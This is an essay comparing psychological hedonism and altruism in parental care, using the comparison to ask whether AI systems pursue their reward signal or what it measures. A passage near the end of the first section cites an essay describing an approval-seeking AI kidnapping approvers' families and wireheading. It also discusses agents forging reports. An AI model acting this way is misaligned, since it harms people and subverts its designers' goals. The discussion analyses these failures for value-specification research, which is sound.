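# Warm glow or the child's welfare: what a person's reward is about, and what follows for specifying the values of AI

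## The question and the four things called reward

People who help someone usually feel good about it. Psychologists and economists call that feeling a warm glow, though economists often use the term more narrowly, for the satisfaction a giver gets from the act of giving itself. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether helpers want the feeling or the other person's good, and researchers in several fields have run experiments to find out. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence. Engineers train many systems with a number, the reward, that goes up when the system does well. Such a system might come to pursue either the number itself or whatever the number measures.

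Suppose a parent with a sick child has three options. The parent can get the child treated, which will work and is the only option that helps the child. The parent can arrange to receive a false report that the child is well, and to forget having arranged it, so that the parent believes the report. Or the parent can take a drug that brings the same relief and warm glow while the child stays ill, even though the parent may still know that the child is ill. The good feeling is equally strong and lasts equally long in each case, and the parent knows all this when choosing.

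Most parents would pick the treatment and find the question odd. In *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, a father writing on an internet forum also puts his children first. He says that when his interests conflict with theirs, he would mostly decide in their favor, even if he suffered more as a result, because his own wellbeing matters less to him than theirs. He adds that he cannot prove this, and it is hard to prove. A defender of psychological hedonism, the claim that each person's only final aim is their own pleasure and freedom from pain, can agree that he would act this way but say he would do it to avoid guilt. A parent can also want the child to be well and, separately, want to feel good, and then what matters is how much weight each desire has when the two conflict.

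### Four senses of "reward"

Some of the trouble comes from the word "reward". When the child recovers, at least three things happen that people call a reward, and it helps to name them separately. The recovery itself, an event in the world, is the reward object. It sets off activity in the parent's brain, the reward signal, which changes what the parent has learned, so that whatever the parent did beforehand becomes a bit more likely next time. The parent's relief and warm glow are felt pleasure.

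People also use "reward" for what an agent is aiming at, as when a friend says that seeing the child well was all the reward the parent wanted. The friend is making a claim about the parent's motive, which could be false even if the recovery, the brain activity and the pleasure all occurred. These three occur together in an ordinary recovery, so we can learn little from it about which of them the parent was trying to bring about.

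We need fewer distinctions for a machine, because we don't have to assume that it feels anything. Suppose a robot that collects empty drink cans receives +1 whenever a can lands in its bin. The +1 is the reward signal and the can in the bin is the reward object. It is still an open question whether the robot aims to get cans into the bin or to receive +1s.

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) urged his field to call the number in a learning program a "reward signal" rather than a "reward", because psychologists and neuroscientists already used "reward" for something else. He quotes the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more" and says that neurons produce the reward signals. Food is a reward in Schultz's sense. The number corresponds to the output of the brain's reward system and does not resemble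 food.

Signal and pleasure are harder to keep apart, and it is easy to slip from one sense of "reward" to another within a sentence. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports on a 2023 discussion in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas distinguished reward from pleasure and pain but disagreed about how they are related. Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures pain in training for the sake of later success, so that the "actual reward" and the sensation diverge. The example shows that something other than present comfort can guide a person. But the "actual reward" here is the achievement, which is an object or an aim, and the example leaves out the athlete's learning signal.

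### Aims, means and causes

A final aim is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental aim is something it wants as a means to something else. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, an introduction for philosophers of mind, quotes examples from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. Schroeder may want, for their own sakes, that his father be happy and that his favourite team win the tournament. He may want to take the bus today only because that is good for the environment. In his best example, he has a final aim of not smelling the cat litter, but he may still want to smell it to find out how urgently it needs cleaning.

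An instrumental desire depends on a belief that one thing will lead to another. If Schroeder learned that the bus pollutes more than his car, he would lose his reason for taking the bus. Similarly, if the parent wants the child's recovery only as a means to relief, the drug would serve as well as the treatment, because it brings the same relief. If the recovery is the final aim, relief is a welcome by-product, and the drug does nothing to achieve that aim.

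The cause of a desire is also distinct from its object. If someone sees an advertisement and comes to want a bicycle, the advertisement caused the desire, but the desire is for a bicycle. Now suppose that years of feeding and soothing a baby set off reward signals in the parent's brain, and that these signals built up the parent's devotion to the child. That would explain where the devotion came from. It would neither show nor rule out that the parent is devoted to reward signals, since this kind of learning might produce a desire for the child's welfare, a desire for the pleasant feeling that went with it, or some of each.

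### How a machine learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the child having an infection. The agent receives an observation, such as a thermometer reading or a doctor's report, which may reveal only part of the state. It picks an action using its policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number.

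A component that Barto calls the critic computes that number. He describes the agent as only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and the critic as another part of the same nervous system rather than something outside the animal. How the critic works in a human brain is disputed, and the standard theory doesn't address this because it takes the reward signal as given.

In this picture, the parent's three options act at three different places. Treatment changes the state. The false report changes the observation but not the state. The drug changes the reward without changing either, if it sets off the learning signal along with the feeling.

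Because good results often come late, most learning agents consider future reward as well as immediate reward when they choose. They learn a value function, written $V$, which estimates the total future reward to expect from each state. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans is not rewarding but has high expected value because it leads to the coffee.

The usual method for learning such estimates is temporal-difference learning. Its idea is to correct an earlier prediction by a later one, without waiting for the final outcome. Haas borrows an example from Sutton: if a forecaster on Monday gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday gives only 60%, Monday's figure was probably too high, and the forecaster can start lowering it before Saturday comes. Formally, when an agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it computes an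 error

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of that error to $V(s)$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than earlier reward. A positive error means that things turned out better than the old estimate implied, and a negative one means worse.

Suppose an agent looks after a child who gets recurrent fevers. In each episode, the child starts out sick, the agent gives medicine, and the child recovers. Giving the medicine brings a reward of 0 and the recovery brings a reward of 10, after which the episode ends with no further reward. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and start both estimates at 0.

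| Fever | Error when the agent gives medicine | New V(sick) | Error when the child recovers | New V(medicated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

During the first fever the agent learns nothing from giving the medicine, because it does not yet expect anything to follow. From the second fever on, the recovery raises the estimated value of the steps before it. With more fevers the estimates approach 10 for the medicated state and 9 for the sick one, and the errors shrink to zero.

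The calculation doesn't settle whether this agent wants the child to recover or wants the 10. It has no term for the child, and a false report that set off the same 10 would have raised the estimate for the preceding state by the same amount. But $V$ is a function of states, so an agent that chooses by it will steer toward the medicated child, and it need not represent its own reward signal to do so. The coffee example separates what is rewarding from what merely leads to reward, but this doesn't settle the question either. To call the coffee rewarding is to say that drinking it sets off the signal, which identifies what causes the learning but not what the agent wants.

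### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total, over time, of a single number the agent receives. The field calls this the reward hypothesis. It does not decide the case in favour of the signal, although it seems to at first.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They start from preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They then prove that a reward depending only on the latest step, with a suitable discount, can reproduce those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory:

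- the agent can compare any two prospects (indifference is allowed);
- its preferences do not run in a circle;
- mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order;
- for any middling prospect there is some gamble between a better and a worse one that is exactly as good.

The fifth concerns time. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor, called the discount, that depends only on that step.

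The proof starts with preferences and constructs a reward function to fit them. A parent who wants only the child's recovery might get 10 for treatment, 0 for the false report and 0 for the drug. A parent who wants only the feeling would get 10 for all three. Both maximise reward in the theorem's sense, so we can't tell whether an agent cares for the child from the fact that its choices can be written as reward maximisation.

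The word "received" in the hypothesis matters more. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a signal that the agent could compute from its own observations from one that an outside observer provides. Suppose the hospital mistakenly reports that the child has recovered. The parent's observations and actions may then be identical to those of a parent whose child really has recovered, in which case no reward defined over observations and actions can score the two histories differently. An outside designer who sees more than the agent does can score them differently. A parent may still care about the difference, even when there is no way to detect it.

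Not everyone accepts the hypothesis. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* presents proofs that no single reward of the usual kind can express certain natural tasks, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that require risk aversion. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding a goal as one number assumes that all outcomes are comparable on one scale. These objections concern which goals a number can express, so their validity doesn't depend on whether the parent wants the feeling or the child's health.

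Textbook usage doesn't help much, because researchers in reinforcement learning use "goal" both for maximising total reward and for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator (*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, 2022).

### Why a designer has to choose

An onlooker can leave the parent's motive undecided, but someone building a machine to look after children has to decide what it will rank plans by. Value specification is the task of stating what a machine is supposed to bring about, in a form it can optimise. The parent's three options score alike if the target is the feeling, or the signal that stands in for it, but very differently if the target is the child's welfare. Including invented figures for the money and effort each option takes changes the ranking too.

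| Option | Good feeling | Child's health | Cost | Net score if the feeling is the target | Net score if the child is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| False report | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| Drug | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | −1 |

If the target is the feeling, treatment ranks last because it costs the most. Its net score is 7 in both columns. As long as treatment is the only option, both kinds of agent will provide it, and a designer watching them cannot tell them apart. The difference shows only once the agent can forge a report or reach the signal.

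*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on the motivations of future AI systems with general, human-like abilities, gives the example of a system whose reward includes human approval and whose motivations fit the reward function too exactly. Such a system could kidnap the families of the people who give approval in order to secure it. The essay treats wireheading, in which an agent produces the reward signal directly without the outcome the signal normally indicates, as a special case of the same failure. Approval under duress corresponds to the parent's false report, and wireheading corresponds to the drug.

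## The argument that a parent ultimately wants the feeling

Psychological hedonism is a form of psychological egoism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* defines egoism as the claim that all of our ultimate desires, or final aims, are egoistic, and says its opponents claim only that some are altruistic. Opponents can therefore grant that parents enjoy helping and sometimes help for the sake of the enjoyment. Egoism is false if even one parent, on one occasion, wants a child's recovery for its own sake.

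Some egoists count wealth, power or survival among people's final aims. Hedonists count only pleasure and freedom from pain, which makes their version of egoism harder to refute. A parent who gives up sleep, savings and health for a child has not gained wealth or safety, but may have gained a good feeling or escaped a bad one.

A hedonist can argue as follows:

1. When a parent helps a child, the parent acts on a desire of their own.
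2. It is pleasant to satisfy a desire.
3. People choose the option whose prospect feels best to them.
4. So what the parent ultimately wants is the pleasant feeling.

The fourth line could be false even if the first three were all true. To reach the conclusion, a hedonist also has to assume that the feeling that accompanies or determines a choice is the purpose of that choice. Most of the dispute is about that assumption, though the premises have problems too.

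### Whose desire it is and what it is for

The first premise is true, but only because it is true of every voluntary act. In *Psychological Egoism*, Feinberg (1978) points out that nobody would deny that a person's motives are their own, but that this implies nothing about what those motives aim at. The egoist needs the much stronger claim that every voluntary act comes from a selfish motive. If acting on one's own desire were enough to make an act selfish, an unselfish act would have to be one that the agent had no motive for.

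The Anglican bishop and moral philosopher Joseph Butler had made the same point two and a half centuries earlier. In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), he agrees that a person's love of a neighbour is as much their own affection as self-love is, and that the pleasure of gratifying it is their own. But if we called all such affections "self-love" for that reason, he argues, we would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what is to his advantage from a man who ruins himself to save a friend or take revenge on an enemy.

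Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, describes this as the difference between the subject of a desire, the person who has it, and its object, what it aims at. The two sometimes coincide, as when a cold person wants a fire only because it warms them. The egoist claims that all desires are like this one, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Moran also thinks it arbitrary to suppose that people can want fame, revenge, twelve-tone music or raw shellfish for their own sakes but never another person's good. This objection is fair against egoists who allow many selfish final aims, but weaker against hedonists, who treat the music, the shellfish and the child's welfare alike as means to pleasure.

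The second premise relies on an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". In one sense, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about. The parent's desire that the child recover is satisfied as soon as the child recovers, even if the parent never hears of it. In the other sense, a person is satisfied when they feel pleased or relieved, and Moran notes that this can happen when they merely think they have got what they wanted. The forged hospital report would relieve the parent without satisfying the desire that the child recover.

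In the first sense, satisfaction trivially follows whenever we get what we want, since that is what the word means. In the second sense, this is only roughly true and has many exceptions. Feinberg observes that people often get what they wanted and feel little, or find that it has "the bitter taste of ashes".

Even a perfect correlation between getting what we want and feeling pleasure would not show that pleasure is what we ultimately want. Feinberg borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. LaFollette (1988), in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, compares Mother Teresa with the businessman J. Paul Getty Jr. Each, we assume, enjoys their own work and would be miserable doing the other's. Doing what we want usually makes us happy, he says, whether what we want is benevolent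 or money-grubbing, so we can't tell from the happiness alone which kind of want it was.

Egoists have two further arguments that don't depend on these ambiguities. The first is that people deceive themselves about their motives. A father may believe that he pushes his daughter at school for her sake when he mostly wants to be proud of her. Feinberg thinks this argument contains no logical mistake but would need a great deal of evidence to get from frequent self-deception to universal self-deception. The second is that adults teach children to be good by rewarding and punishing them. That explains how people come to have their motives, but the cause of a desire needn't be its object, as in the example of the advertisement and the bicycle.

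### Butler's reply

In his best-known argument, Butler goes further and tries to use the pleasure of helping as evidence against the hedonist. If we had no appetite for food, he says, we would enjoy eating no more than swallowing a stone. The pleasure depends on an earlier "affection", or desire, for the thing itself. In the same way, a parent who hears that their child is out of danger feels great relief, while a stranger who overhears the news feels very little. The obvious explanation is that the parent already wanted the child to be well.

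Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln, which he warns may be apocryphal. Lincoln was telling a fellow coach passenger that selfishness lies behind all good deeds when they passed a sow squealing because her piglets were drowning in a slough. He stopped the coach, pulled the piglets out, and then said he had done it for his own peace of mind, since he would have worried about the sow all day. Feinberg asks why saving the piglets should have given Lincoln peace of mind if he didn't care about them. If their welfare troubled him, he already wanted something other than his own peace of mind.

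Butler accepts that people also love themselves. He describes self-love as a general desire for one's own happiness, alongside particular desires for food, honour, revenge or a friend's good. On his account, self-love can't make anyone happy without these other desires, because happiness consists in gratifying them. He also says benevolence can be gratified in two ways: as a virtuous principle, by the awareness of trying to do good, and as a natural affection, only when the other person actually benefits. A parent who feels good about having tried, though the treatment failed, has only the first gratification.

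The parent's relief may show, as Butler argues, that the parent wanted the child to recover, but it doesn't show that the parent wanted this for its own sake. People are also pleased when they get things they want only as a means to something else. If the father who pushes his daughter at school wants her to pass her exams only so that he can boast about her, he will still be delighted when she passes. His delight presupposes a desire that she pass, just as Butler says, but that desire is instrumental. A hedonist can likewise say that the parent wants the child to recover because it will bring relief, and is pleased when it happens.

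If each desire is for the sake of another, the series has to stop somewhere, but Feinberg argues that it can't stop at satisfaction. Someone who says that people desire only satisfaction must say which desire is being satisfied. If the answer is "their desire for satisfaction", the question recurs without end.

This argument works against a hedonist who thinks pleasure is just the satisfaction of desire, but not against one who thinks it is a feeling that can occur without any prior desire. Feinberg accepts that some pleasures, such as a sweet taste or the warmth of a bath, are like that, but replies that people rarely act for the sake of such sensations, and that Christian martyrs who faced the lions were surely not seeking them. But a hedonist needn't restrict pleasure to the bodily kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) gives examples, such as relaxed moods and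 listening to music, in which pleasure seems to have no object that the person could report wanting. A warm glow might be a feeling of this sort, one that people are built to have when they see a child doing well.

A loud alarm is unpleasant even to someone who doesn't care what set it off. If the sow's squealing upset Lincoln in the same way, rescuing the piglets could have relieved him without his having wanted anything for them beforehand. This may be a less natural reading of the story, but Butler's argument doesn't exclude it.

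Feinberg also appeals to the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to get it. He imagines a man named Jones who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport or other people, and wants only to be happy. Jones will surely be unhappy, and Feinberg infers that happy people must want other things for their own sakes. But the paradox shows at most that Jones is pursuing happiness badly, because a person whose only final aim is pleasure could have learned to get it by becoming absorbed in something else, such as raising a child.

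### The argument from evolution

If neither the pleasure of helping nor the choice to help reveals a person's final aim, it is hard to know what that aim is. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober and the theoretical biologist David Sloan Wilson looked to evolution for an answer. According to Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, they believed that social psychology, including Daniel Batson's experiments on helping, had failed to prove the case for altruism because someone can always invent an "internal reward", such as relief from guilt, to explain an apparently altruistic act. So they asked which kind of parent natural selection was likely to produce.

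They chose parents because parental care avoids a separate dispute among biologists about how altruism could evolve. Biologists use "altruism" for behaviour that helps another organism reproduce at a cost to one's own reproduction. Looking after a child usually spreads the parent's own genes, so it isn't altruism in this sense. The parent may still want the child's welfare for its own sake, which is altruism in the psychological sense.

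In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, a critique of the book, Stich (2006) details how the two kinds of parent would make decisions. Both notice that the child needs help and form a belief about which action would help most. The altruistic parent has a final desire to do whatever is most helpful for the child, which combines with that belief to lead directly to the action.

The hedonistic parent ultimately wants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and needs a further belief for this desire to lead them to help. In what Stich calls future pain hedonism, the parent believes they will feel bad later if they don't help. In current pain hedonism, the parent already feels bad because the child needs help, notices this, and believes helping will make the feeling stop.

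Sober and Wilson compare the designs on three counts. The first is availability, since selection can spread only traits that some ancestors already had. The second is the energy needed to build and run the mechanism. They see no reason to think the altruistic design does worse on either. The third is reliability, which matters a great deal because parents who fail to look after their children may never have grandchildren. They think the altruistic design is more reliable, and they give four arguments for this.

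Two of the arguments are about the feelings that current pain hedonism requires. The parent has to feel bad whenever they believe that the child is in trouble, but this link will sometimes fail. The feelings also have to be strong enough that a child's wellbeing pleases the parent more than chocolate ice cream or a head massage does, and Sober and Wilson suspect that this would take some "tricky engineering".

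Stich replies that natural selection has solved this sort of problem many times. Fear depends on a link between believing that one is in danger and feeling afraid, and seeing a tiger has to cause much more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could in principle have given us a final desire to take protective action without fear, but it didn't. Stich also reports a remark by the philosopher Edouard Machery that altruistic parents pose a design problem too, since they have many final desires and the desire to help the child has to outweigh the others most of the time. I find no answer to this in the two arguments as Sober and Wilson state them, and neither argument applies to future pain hedonism, which does not require the parent to feel bad before acting.

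The third argument is that a second motive provides a backup. A parent with both a hedonistic and an altruistic motive has two routes from noticing the child's need to helping. If each route failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, both would fail together only one time in a hundred. Stich agrees that backups improve reliability, but they also have disadvantages, and natural selection often doesn't produce them; people have no spare heart or liver, for example. The argument also doesn't show that the backup must be altruistic, because a parent moved by both present distress and fear of future guilt would have two routes, both hedonistic.

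The fourth argument is the one Stich takes seriously. Suppose a parent gets up every night to comfort a baby who won't stop crying, and ends up feeling worse each time. A hedonistic parent who learns from experience should begin to doubt that helping brings relief, and the desire to help should fade along with the belief. Sober and Wilson say the desire would survive only if the parent were in the grip of "an unalterable illusion". An altruistic parent's desire to help wouldn't fade for this reason, because that parent never helped for the sake of relief.

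Stich thinks it is a little hasty to conclude that a parent whose help brought no relief would stop believing that helping brings relief. The parent might instead decide that they had picked the wrong way to comfort the baby, and go on believing that effective help would bring relief. But he agrees that the hedonistic design depends on a belief that experience, or just a bad theory, could overturn. A parent who lost that belief would provide care only by accident.

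Stich replies that the crucial state may not be an ordinary belief. Psychologists and linguists describe states, which he calls sub-doxastic, that guide thought but hardly respond to evidence. If Noam Chomsky is right, speakers follow grammatical rules that they can't state, and go on following them even if they hold mistaken theories about grammar. Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that infants have innate assumptions about physical objects that survive into adulthood, even in people who learn a physics that contradicts them. Evolution could have fixed "I will feel bad unless I help my child" in a parent's mind in the same way. The hedonistic parent would then be as reliable as the altruistic one.

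This reply makes the two parents very hard to tell apart. A hedonistic parent with this fixed assumption would still want to help the child after being offered the drug, because learning that the drug would bring relief even if the child went untreated doesn't change the assumption. Stich still calls the desire to help instrumental, because the parent has it only as a way to avoid feeling bad. An altruist could object that an instrumental desire ought to weaken when the person learns that the means is unnecessary, and this one doesn't. Whether the parent counts as a hedonist then depends on whether we define an instrumental desire by what produces it or by how it responds to evidence.

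In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Armin Schulz argues that the evolutionary case survives Stich's challenges. His argument has some merit, since Sober and Wilson claimed only that selection was unlikely to have made us purely egoistic, and Stich describes a possibility without showing that it is likely. For Stich's possibility to hold, selection would have had to supply both the fixed assumption and the desire for pleasure, while the altruistic design needs neither to produce care. But nobody has measured how readily either design could arise or what resources it would need to run, so it is hard to say how much more likely the altruistic one is.

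Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open whether parents are hedonists. In a later conference abstract, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2013), he says it is far from clear that psychological altruism exists. But according to a review of *The Moral Psychology Handbook* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, if the chapter by Stich and his co-authors is right, there is currently no serious evidence for egoism from evolutionary theory or the science of the mind.

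### Feeling as the common currency of choice

The hedonistic parents in this debate reason from a belief about what will make them feel better. In *Human Motives* (2024), the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes and then argues against a stronger form of hedonism that doesn't need that belief. This form rests on the third premise, that people choose the option whose prospect feels best.

On this view, a person deciding what to do imagines each option and feels some degree of pleasure or displeasure at the thought of it. In Carruthers's example, someone wonders whether to take honey from a hive and get stung. Honey and stings have little in common, but the thought of one is pleasant and the thought of the other unpleasant, so the person can weigh them on a single scale. Carruthers accepts that feeling is the "common currency" of human and animal decisions in this sense.

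Suppose a parent has to decide whether to spend the night in a hospital chair. The thought of the child waking up alone feels bad to degree 8, say, and the thought of the chair feels bad to degree 3, so the parent stays. The parent needn't predict that staying will feel good or that leaving will bring guilt. According to the publisher's description of the book, the feelings become part of how the person represents the options, and make them attractive or repulsive. Sober and Wilson's fourth argument therefore doesn't apply, because it is directed at a belief about future relief that the parent doesn't need to have.

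"The option whose prospect feels best" can mean either the option that the parent expects to feel best afterwards or the option that is most pleasant to think about now. Confusing the two can make it seem that the parent stays for the sake of the feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Justin Gosling thought that hedonism owes much of its lasting appeal to people switching between readings of this kind. He thought that being pleased at the prospect of something often causes people to want it for its own sake.

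The two readings predict different choices for the parent with a sick child. The parent would feel equally good after treating the child or taking the drug, so expected feelings give no reason to prefer the treatment. But the parent is horrified by the thought of taking the drug while the child stays ill, so if present feelings decide, the parent picks the treatment. The present feeling then explains the choice, but it can hardly be what the parent hopes to get by choosing, since the parent has it beforehand.

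A hedonist could answer that the parent wants the immediate relief of having made the right decision. This answer is harder to rule out, because the relief arrives with the decision. But it wouldn't explain why this decision brings relief and the other doesn't.

Carruthers bases his own answer on a theory of pleasure. He argues that pleasure is a representation, somewhat like a perception, rather than a feature of experience that is good in itself. If it were such a feature, he thinks, the common currency would lead to hedonism. When someone enjoys a ripe strawberry, the pleasure represents the taste as good to some degree, which makes it seem worthwhile to keep eating. When someone is about to save a life, the anticipated pleasure consists in the rescue seeming valuable to them. They act because the rescue seems good, not because they think it will make them feel good.

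A parent who gives medicine because a thermometer reads 40 degrees relies on the reading but is concerned about the fever. In roughly the same way, on Carruthers's account, a parent relies on a feeling to compare options, and the feeling is about those options. Someone could become interested in the feeling itself, just as someone could want a low reading and cool the thermometer to get it. But the fact that people use feelings to decide doesn't show that they are interested in the feelings themselves.

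Butler thought that pleasure in a thing presupposes a desire for it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on a later book, Carruthers reverses this order of explanation but keeps Butler's conclusion. He argues that desire should be explained by pleasure, and that to desire an outcome is to represent it with pleasure built in. He rejects the common view that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. People are often pleased to have finished an unpleasant task, but they rarely want the task to continue or want to start another.

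Carruthers has to explain what would make a pleasure correct or incorrect. He says that pleasure carries information about adaptive value, meaning what has tended to help an organism spread its genes, including through its relatives. An egoist might object that the parent's pleasure in the child's recovery is then really about the parent's genes. Carruthers replies that pleasure doesn't represent adaptive value as such; to the person, the outcome just seems good. That seems right, since a biological function isn't a person's aim. But the egoist can still ask why the outcome seems simply good rather than good for the parent, and the biology doesn't settle that. Philosophers also disagree about what pleasure is, so anyone who rejects the representational theory will need another reason to resist the hedonist.

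Carolyn Morillo did reject it. Carruthers lists her book *Contingent Creatures* (1995) among works that treat pleasure as a part of experience that attracts us by itself. On her view, a person wants only the reward event, the inner occurrence of pleasure, for its own sake, and wants other things because they lead to it. The parent then values the child's recovery as someone who wants coffee values grinding the beans. Carruthers and Morillo can agree about every feeling the parent has in the hospital and about how those feelings affect the decision. They disagree about whether the parent ultimately wants the feeling or the thing the feeling is about.

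Someone who believes that parents want their children's welfare for its own sake can reply in two ways. They can keep the first premise, accept the second as a rough generalisation, and reject the third. Sober and Wilson's altruistic design does this by letting the desire to help lead to action without any feeling in between, and research that separates wanting something from liking it may give this reply some support. Or they can follow Carruthers, who keeps all three premises but denies that the feeling that decides a choice is the goal of the choice. A hedonist has to defend the assumption that the feeling is the goal, and so has to reject the idea that pleasure in a child's recovery presents the recovery itself as worth wanting. The hedonist must also explain why a parent who knows that the drug would feel just as good still chooses the treatment.

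## Choices in which the feeling and the fact come apart

The parent who turns down the drug gives up no happiness, because treatment would feel just as good. A hedonist can therefore say that the two options were tied and the parent chose treatment out of habit. A better test is a choice between the child's welfare and the parent's own happiness. Hedonists and their opponents should predict different answers, and we can ask people what they would do.

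### A parent who will believe the wrong thing

Suppose a parent has to choose between two futures. In the first, the child thrives, but the parent will believe for the rest of their life that the child is suffering. In the second, the child suffers, but the parent will believe that the child is thriving. Either way, the parent forgets the choice immediately and never learns the truth. The parent and child also live far apart, so the parent's grief can't harm the child.

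A parent who ultimately wants to feel good should pick the second future, which offers decades of contentment without guilt, because the parent won't remember choosing it. A parent who ultimately wants the child to do well should pick the first and accept the grief.

Most parents would presumably say they would pick the first. Some might hesitate, but that doesn't make them hedonists, because a parent can care about their own suffering as well as the child's. Even a parent who would accept the grief only to spare the child something terrible gives the child's welfare some weight of its own, which is incompatible with psychological hedonism.

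### The experience machine

In the best-known choice of this kind, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974, *The Experience Machine*) imagines a machine that stimulates a person's brain to produce any experience they would like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while their body floats in a tank. Users pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Once inside, they think it is all really happening. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you wouldn't. He thinks we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that we also want to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with a world that people didn't make.

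Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989 and added an example about children. He says few of us would want our children to have a very happy life that rested on deceptions they never detected, with friends who privately sneered at their work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful. In this example the child has the false beliefs, and the parent judges that the child's good feelings are not enough.

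Philosophers mostly use the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. Psychological hedonism is a separate claim about what people want. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, defends the view about well-being and objects that Nozick conflates the two when asking what "matters" to us. He denies that the thought experiment settles what is good for us, but he grants that it shows we care about more than our experiences, which is the important point for a question about what parents want.

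But Nozick's version leaves out the child, because he stipulates that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. Some people won't accept this stipulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* lists survey answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son" and treats them as possible failures to follow the instructions. That is reasonable in a study of well-being, but these answers would be among the most relevant in a study of what parents care about.

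### What people choose in surveys

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard doubted that people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they value reality, so he reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to leave it. If attachment to reality explains the refusals, most people should want to leave the program. In one version your real life is in a maximum-security prison, and in another you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

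*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) attributed the answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes the bias in ordinary choices. In one experiment, students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. In another, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% preferred the one researchers had marked as their current service, and only 6% preferred the other group's. The same bias would push people in opposite directions in the two stories, because keeping things as they are means staying in reality in Nozick's and staying in the machine in De Brigard's.

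In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to write a less biased scenario. A stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one to stay in, and he will forget having chosen. Participants say which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring any effect on his family.

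Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people who value both reality and pleasure could still send Boris into the machine, because he would be much happier there. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in or out of the machine.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a workshop presentation, describes a later pair of surveys in which people chose what would be best for themselves. One group also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be permanently out of contact.

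| Scenario | Survey | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | Weijers, 2014 | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine; real life is prison | De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine; real life is Monaco | De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers, 2014 | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland, 2017 | 81 | 10% |
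| Oneself, happier in the machine | Weijers, 2018 | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines | Weijers, 2018 | 101 | 68% |

We can't treat Nozick's expected answer as a fixed fact about people, but I don't think De Brigard's results help the hedonist much. Half the students turned down life as a millionaire in Monaco, though it was real and presumably very pleasant, so they seem to have based their choice on neither pleasure nor reality. Perhaps they disliked the risk, which De Brigard (2025) adds to his list of explanations in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, or didn't want to leave the people they knew. The groups were also very small.

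Of the gap of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's original and the first Boris story, Weijers attributes 16 points to removing distracting details from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to removing the advantage of the status quo. Status quo bias therefore explains less than a third of the gap in his data.

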